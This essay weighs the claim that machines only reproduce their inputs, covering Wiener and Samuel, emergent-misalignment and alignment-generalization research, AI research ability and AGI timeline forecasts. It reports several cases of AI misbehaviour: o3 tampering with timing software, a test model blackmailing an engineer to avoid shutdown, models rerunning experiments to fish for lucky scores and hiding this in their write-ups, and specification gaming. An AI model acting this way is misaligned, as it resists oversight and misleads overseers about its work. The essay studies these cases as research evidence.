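In 1960, two well-known researchers disagreed about the argument about goals in the journal *Science*. One was Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wrote that people often infer from this that a machine must always remain under human control, and so dismiss the dangers. He rejected both the belief and the inference.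 His main evidence was the checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel.

Wiener predicted that machines would act too fast for people to intervene, and that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. He also thought that someone might well use a learning machine to decide when to launch weapons in a future war. Nobody could train it on such wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He advised people to make sure beforehand that the goal they gave a machine was "the purpose which we really desire".

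Samuel replied that September. In the excerpts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he restated the belief Wiener had attacked, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless the machine malfunctions. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This was consistent with his own experience. His program played better than he did, but he had written its learning procedure and fixed its goal, and it never pursued any other.

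Samuel's statement is true of the war machine in Wiener's example, which has no aims of its own and does what its score rewards, but the country is still destroyed. OpenAI's o3 did something similar on a small scale when it tampered with the software that timed its programs. Anyone who forecasts safety from Samuel's premise must also assume that programmers can foresee every subsidiary aim that follows from the goals they set. Turing had already criticized the same assumption about the consequences of facts.

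Neither man gave a date, so their forecasts are hard to score. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments written no later than 1981, Samuel called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", which was fair for the first twenty years. He also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, when Wiener believed that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel thought Wiener had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones.

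### A model trained on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can acquire harmful behaviour that nobody had specified, even indirectly through a score to maximise. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that contained a security hole. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

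Specialists had not expected emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, write that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also called the effect surprising, but they reproduced it and found it in other subjects. When they trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers about health, law or mathematics had similar effects, while training on correct answers did not.

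Wang and colleagues saw the same spread when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the training drew on something already in the model. This is plausible, because models learn from text that includes many villains. If so, the malice did come from the input, counting everything the model had learned from. But the people who chose the training examples had not tried to give the model the aim of harming anyone, so they could not have predicted the malice from Samuel's rule that a machine's intentions are its programmer's.

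The implications of the examples seem to matter as much as their content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the spread disappeared. One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about which sort of author to imitate, and a teacher who writes insecure code for a class differs from a programmer who gives it to a customer without disclosing the flaws.

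Even without that framing, the behaviour does not appear in every answer. The same paper reports a misalignment rate of 27.7 per cent in its own experiment, while a model that Li and colleagues trained on bad medical advice had a rate of 4.5 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect quite brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

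Wang and colleagues also eliminated the misalignment in their tests by training on about 200 good examples, but some misalignment may have remained undetected. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests no longer detected the problem after later harmless training, but it still appeared on questions that resembled the original bad examples.

### How far good training spreads

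If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow set of examples, developers would like good behaviour to spread in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to achieve this with some older Claude models. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them.

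They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well, and took only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

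Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, had similar success at OpenAI. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model did better than one that had only ordinary training on 44 of 53 separately designed tests. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model also cheated less on programming tasks.

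OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent with documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs, and found that such improvements survived reinforcement learning.

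The same training can also affect models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values because of the earlier documents.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgment, not a measured rate, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The judgment is also compatible with the reported successes, since researchers usually write up the method that worked best after trying many others.

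### Predicting the spread

Someone who assumed that training changes only the behaviour it targets would not have predicted emergent misalignment, but 10,000 examples of good conduct also did much less than we would expect if every lesson spread everywhere. Researchers have since found better ways to predict how the effects of training spread, though none is complete.

One method is to measure how similar a question is to the training examples, using the numbers the model computes internally as it reads them. Li and colleagues took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. Before any bad training, they recorded these numbers for each question and each training example, then measured how far each question was from the average training example. After the bad training, the closer questions tended to get more malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was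 −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance grew.

That figure somewhat overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and from whichever part of the network gave the best result. Predictions for single questions would be less accurate. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal numbers before training could be used to predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards.

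Li and colleagues take their result as evidence against the idea that these models simply switch to an evil character. When they told ordinary models to act evil, the answers showed no consistent relationship with distance. But Wang and colleagues could increase or reduce misalignment by adjusting an internal feature they associate with a toxic character. Both findings could be true if such a feature exists and bad training activates it more strongly for some questions than others.

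People's judgments of similarity can be misleading. To a person, the advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used look less like the test than the practice dilemmas do, yet the conversations worked better. This result does not show whether they were also further from the test by Li and colleagues' measure.

Distance helps to predict which questions a behaviour will spread to. To predict how often it will appear in a new subject, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used its rate in the subject the model was trained on:

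Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α is −1 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would give them to about 16 per cent of questions in the other subject. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the other rate would rise to about 31 per cent.

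Mukherjee and colleagues fitted such lines to four models at a time and used them to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). A forecaster can use this method only after training a model and testing it in one subject, and also needs results from other models to fit the line.

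Common ways to restrain training, such as penalizing large parameters, reduced the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects mainly by making the model learn less. Changing only the last few layers of the network, the final stages of its calculation, reduced the spread even when the model had learned the behaviour well. Limiting changes to those layers made little difference for sycophancy. A model that learned to flatter people who asked legal questions flattered people who asked about other subjects about as often, while unsafe advice usually spread only partly.

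## Versions of the claim in current forecasts

Most people decide what to expect from AI with much less to go on than researchers, who can examine the numbers inside a model. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a survey about what an AI system does when it responds to a question. Forty-five per cent of people thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent that a person writes each answer. Only 28 per cent picked the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27 per cent. News reports sometimes encourage such beliefs. A Fox News report on a September 2024 poll said that AI programs can only "sort, remix and regurgitate" information from somewhere else.

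People who believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database might trust its facts too much, because a database does not invent court cases. They might also expect too little of AI in research, because a database has no entry for the proof of an unsolved conjecture. The correct option describes how developers train a base model, but it can also mislead, and several critics drew wrong conclusions from it about what language models could never do.

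Sceptical specialists in 2026 make narrower claims. They accept that AI has proved important theorems, but they doubt that it can ask deep questions, invent research methods, or succeed where a computer cannot check the work.

### Proving and asking

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that machines take over mathematics in stages. Calculators took over arithmetic, programs such as Mathematica took over most of the rearranging of formulas, and AI is now taking over proof. Ord considers the deepest part of mathematics to be choosing important questions and opening new fields, as mathematicians did with probability theory in the 17th century. He sees very little evidence that AI can do this.

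Part of Ord's argument is that there are too many possible mathematical statements to search one by one. A line of 80 characters chosen from 50 symbols can be filled in about 10¹³⁶ ways. Most are gibberish, but Ord estimates that the mathematical statements among them still outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled one statement every microsecond would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Being able to recognize a good question is therefore not enough to find one. Mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the few questions worth asking.

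The number of possible proofs also grows very rapidly with length, yet AI finds correct ones after trying only a tiny fraction, so the number of possibilities alone doesn't explain why questions should be harder for AI than proofs. Ord's other reason is better. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is right, but nothing comparable can confirm that a question is deep, so developers have neither good training data nor a reliable reward for teaching models to ask deep questions. Ord allows that models might have picked up this skill "for free" while reading mathematics or learning to prove things.

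AI systems have probably picked up some ability to ask good questions. Working on a long proof requires repeatedly asking smaller questions, such as which intermediate result would help, and a system that asks good ones will finish more proofs. A proof checker therefore indirectly rewards useful questions, but not those that open a new field, because their value may take decades to become clear.

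Ord also measures how much information a question contains. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question of whether it is true contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. By this measure, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add at most one bit to the question. Like mutual information, the measure leaves out the work of finding the answer. It can show that a question contains a lot of information, but not that questions are harder to find than proofs.

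Ord's own examples make it hard to say what AI lacks. In the 19th century, mathematicians began to study curved spaces, spaces with more than three dimensions, and fractals. Ord thinks somebody could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, yet it took people two thousand years to think of them. If so, people had the necessary knowledge all along and still missed the ideas. Important new fields are also rare, so AI's failure to found one within months of proving its first important theorems is weak evidence that it can't.

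The proofs of Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis came after Ord's essay but do not contradict it, because people had posed both questions. In the 1970s, Lenat's program AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture by itself, but Goldbach had already proposed it.

Some more direct evidence comes from outside mathematics. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system whose agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. The only human help with the research was a sentence or two setting the area. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly suitable for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody compared these reviews with human decisions, so the marks are only a rough guide. The results suggest that agents can find questions to work on, but not yet very good ones.

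### Research ideas before and after testing

Experts often disagree about whether a research idea is new, and they may change their minds after someone tries it. Natural language processing researchers in an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether the model's ideas led to better research.

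They recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea at random, without saying whether it came from a person or from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

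| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with so few projects the final differences could be due to chance. The model was good at writing proposals that sounded promising but much worse at proposing things that worked. After testing, reviewers found the two sets of ideas about equally novel, so this weakness was not a lack of originality.

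Some of that novelty may have been false. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, most of them proposals made with Si and colleagues' method. In 24 per cent, the document either matched an existing method step by step or borrowed a large part of one without credit, and the earlier researchers confirmed this. The figure rose to 36 per cent when cases where those researchers could not be reached were included. The confirmed cases included two of the four proposals that Si's group had published as examples, both of which had passed the automatic check for copying.

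The knowledge claim, in its narrow sense, is therefore true of perhaps a quarter to a third of these documents. The experts rated about another third as mostly or completely original. The rest overlapped somewhat with earlier work, as much research does. Gupta and Pruthi did not have the experts check human proposals for copying in the same way, so it is unclear how much worse the model was than people. But their result is a good reason to distrust high novelty ratings from reviewers who were not looking for copying.

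### A training method the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test by Epoch AI of whether AI can invent a method. Epoch picked a recent human invention, a training technique called SDPO in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave two models whose training data ended too early to include SDPO, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialized chips, without internet access. Epoch asked them to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing one, and compared their gains with those from SDPO.

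Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded changes beyond the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. According to Owen's full report, Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, effectively no improvement.

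Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If luck typically moves a score by one point, the best of 20 identical runs will be almost two points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all.

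This is weaker evidence than it first appears for the view that AI can't invent methods it has not seen. Descriptions of SDPO were probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, yet neither matched it. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of it, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it and stopped after several disappointing experiments. If models fail even when the method was in their training data, a lack of ideas can't be the only reason the older models failed, and they must also have trouble getting an idea to work.

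The test also had no human control group. Epoch chose SDPO because it had succeeded, and many researchers with the same computing budget would presumably have failed to find anything as good. A score of 15 per cent shows that these models could not be relied on to match a successful paper, but not how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer each one from scratch. One question was how language models' personas are structured and controlled, and the other was how to detect when data in tables have shifted from the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing for experiments. The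 people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented computers, and their first ideas were much like the original authors'. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, often ones they had made up, and dropped them when the first results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

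When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own coding tool, repeated one of the projects and failed in much the same ways.

These failures do not fit very well with the belief that machines only reproduce their inputs. The persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark on any measure. Its reviewer found it potentially interesting that training a model on only the *style* of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave broadly, although training on harmful answers can. The reviewer of the other paper, however, complained that much of it repeated earlier work. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents mainly lacked creativity or judgment. When an agent gives up a good idea after one weak experiment, the problem is more a lack of persistence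 than a lack of ideas.

Before the experiment, 12 team members made predictions. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that the reviewers would at least weakly recommend accepting a paper. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but 9 of the 11 who answered a question about technical problems wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The study is early evidence at best, because it involved only two papers and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, it suggests that forecasters should treat engineering and research judgment as separate skills.

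### Work that a computer can check

Agents do much better at research when the goal is to improve a numerical score. In one contest, the aim is to train a network to recognize 94 per cent of a standard set of small photographs as quickly as possible on a single chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result so far but also exploited loopholes in the task. Kirgis and colleagues list several other projects in which agents beat people at improving a fixed score.

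It is reasonable to expect AI to advance first where a computer can check the work, but the claim that it will succeed only there is already wrong. AI agents now succeed on a large share of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which include animations and architectural drawings. People judge the results, since no computer can check whether a client would accept them.

The line between the two sorts of work can also move. An idea for a training method is hard to judge by reading it, but a computer can test it by running the experiment. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) cites work by Si's group in which a search guided by such experiments found methods that beat the ones it started from. Reinforcement learning on the results worked less well because it could make the model keep proposing the same few ideas.

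AI reviewers might eventually verify whole papers. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that human experts later found. But both papers it reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

### Why Patel and Erdil disagree

The most prominent argument for a general forecast based on the speed of progress in mathematics comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

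Patel accepts Ord's description of what AI can do but draws the opposite conclusion. AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so it may be able to do a great deal without that ability. Mathematicians care about proofs largely because they lead to new concepts, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel also argues that progress in AI often comes from combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Researchers had already been using attention, its main ingredient, and one of Patel's friends argues that they could have put the design together two years earlier.

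If Patel is right, a machine that can only recombine what people have written could still speed up AI research a great deal. He cites some evidence that AI already does. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic was more cautious about larger steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the company said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

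Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in AI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can improve on without cheating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Wu's objection still partly holds, because the models in Epoch's test had a clear measure and tried to get high scores by luck anyway.

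The Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he doubts that better software alone can produce a long run of rapid improvement if the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. He does not give imitation as the reason for his forecast, and on his view even highly original AI could be held back by a lack of chips and experiments. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts it above 50 per cent.

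Some forecasts are also long because of physical work, a reason unrelated to originality. Anthropic, for example, expects progress in robots to be slow mostly because of prices.

### Surveys about general intelligence

The largest recent survey leaves out physical work. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system on sale to the public that beats 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

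Because of the condition, someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and would not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. The definition is also strict. A system could make original discoveries in every science and still not qualify because it was unreliable at bookkeeping or cost ten times as much as a bookkeeper. A late date is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster doubts machines can be original.

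The panel's nearer forecasts are easier to compare with a trend. When the survey began, the best model could complete software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, with an 80 per cent success rate. The median expert expected this to rise to eight-hour tasks by 2030. The length of tasks that models complete half the time has doubled every seven months over the long run. At that rate, the 80 per cent length would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the experts were expecting a marked slowdown. Early results suggested faster progress than they expected. They predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR announced that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

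A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, comes closer to the belief that machines only reproduce their inputs. In its 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76 per cent of 475 respondents, most of them academics, said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents could have said this because they think trained networks can only imitate, or because they think the networks are too unreliable or learn too slowly from experience. The result is also little evidence of when AGI will arrive, because companies do more than scale up what they have. They had already added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning to language models before the report came out.

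### Three checks for bias

It can be hard to tell whether a forecaster has a reason or is relying on a slogan. Useful signs of a reason are that the forecaster names what the machine is missing, says what result would count against the forecast, and changes the forecast when such a result arrives.

Ord says the missing input is feedback on whether a question is good, and Erdil says it is computing power and data. But the claim that "AI can only remix" doesn't specify what a task needs that remixing cannot supply. The 76 per cent in the AAAI survey may have had good reasons for their answer, but we can't learn them from the figure alone.

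Optimists who expect skill in mathematics to carry over to other work should also have to explain why it would. "It proved the Riemann hypothesis, so it will soon be able to run a company" is as unsupported as "it can only remix". Patel does give a reason for AI research, where computers can measure the results. For everything else, he relies on AI researchers finding more general methods of learning. He points out that companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models later proved useful in many other fields. This argument is fair but weaker than the one about AI research. Patel himself says that current systems are still worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos.

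Erdil and Kokotajlo both made forecasts for 2027, which can soon be checked. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Ord does not say what would count as a deep question from a machine. One possible test is whether mathematicians who did not help build the system choose to work on its question, though that could take years.

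Patel suggests testing how quickly an AI that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Failure would be hard to interpret, because Einstein relied on what 19th-century physicists had learned about light and electromagnetism, which no text from before 1700 contains. The machine might fail because it lacked this information, and a person limited to the same texts would probably fail too.

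Patel does well on the last check. Two years before his essay, he had asked the head of Anthropic why language models with so much knowledge had not connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. After they did so in mathematics, he changed his forecast within about three months. Erdil has changed his forecast too. In April 2025, Patel's podcast published an interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", though "AGI" in that title may not mean quite the same thing as "full automation" in Erdil's current forecast.

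80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. Changing a forecast isn't always a good sign, since people can overreact to impressive news. But if forecasts are unbiased, new evidence should lengthen them about as often as it shortens them, so a group that keeps shortening its estimates probably started with ones that were too long, for whatever reason. LEAP's panel moved less, in a survey that closed before the Navier–Stokes proof. Over nine months its experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and 11 per cent of the panel lowered theirs by more than a point.

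Optimists have to take the evidence from the research tests of July and October 2026 into account. Epoch plans to expand and repeat its test, which would be useful to both sides if each new round uses a method published after the models' training data end. If a model matched such a method without having seen it, the claim that AI can't invent research methods would be false. If the best models of late 2027 still achieve only about 15 per cent of the human gain, Patel should push his date back.
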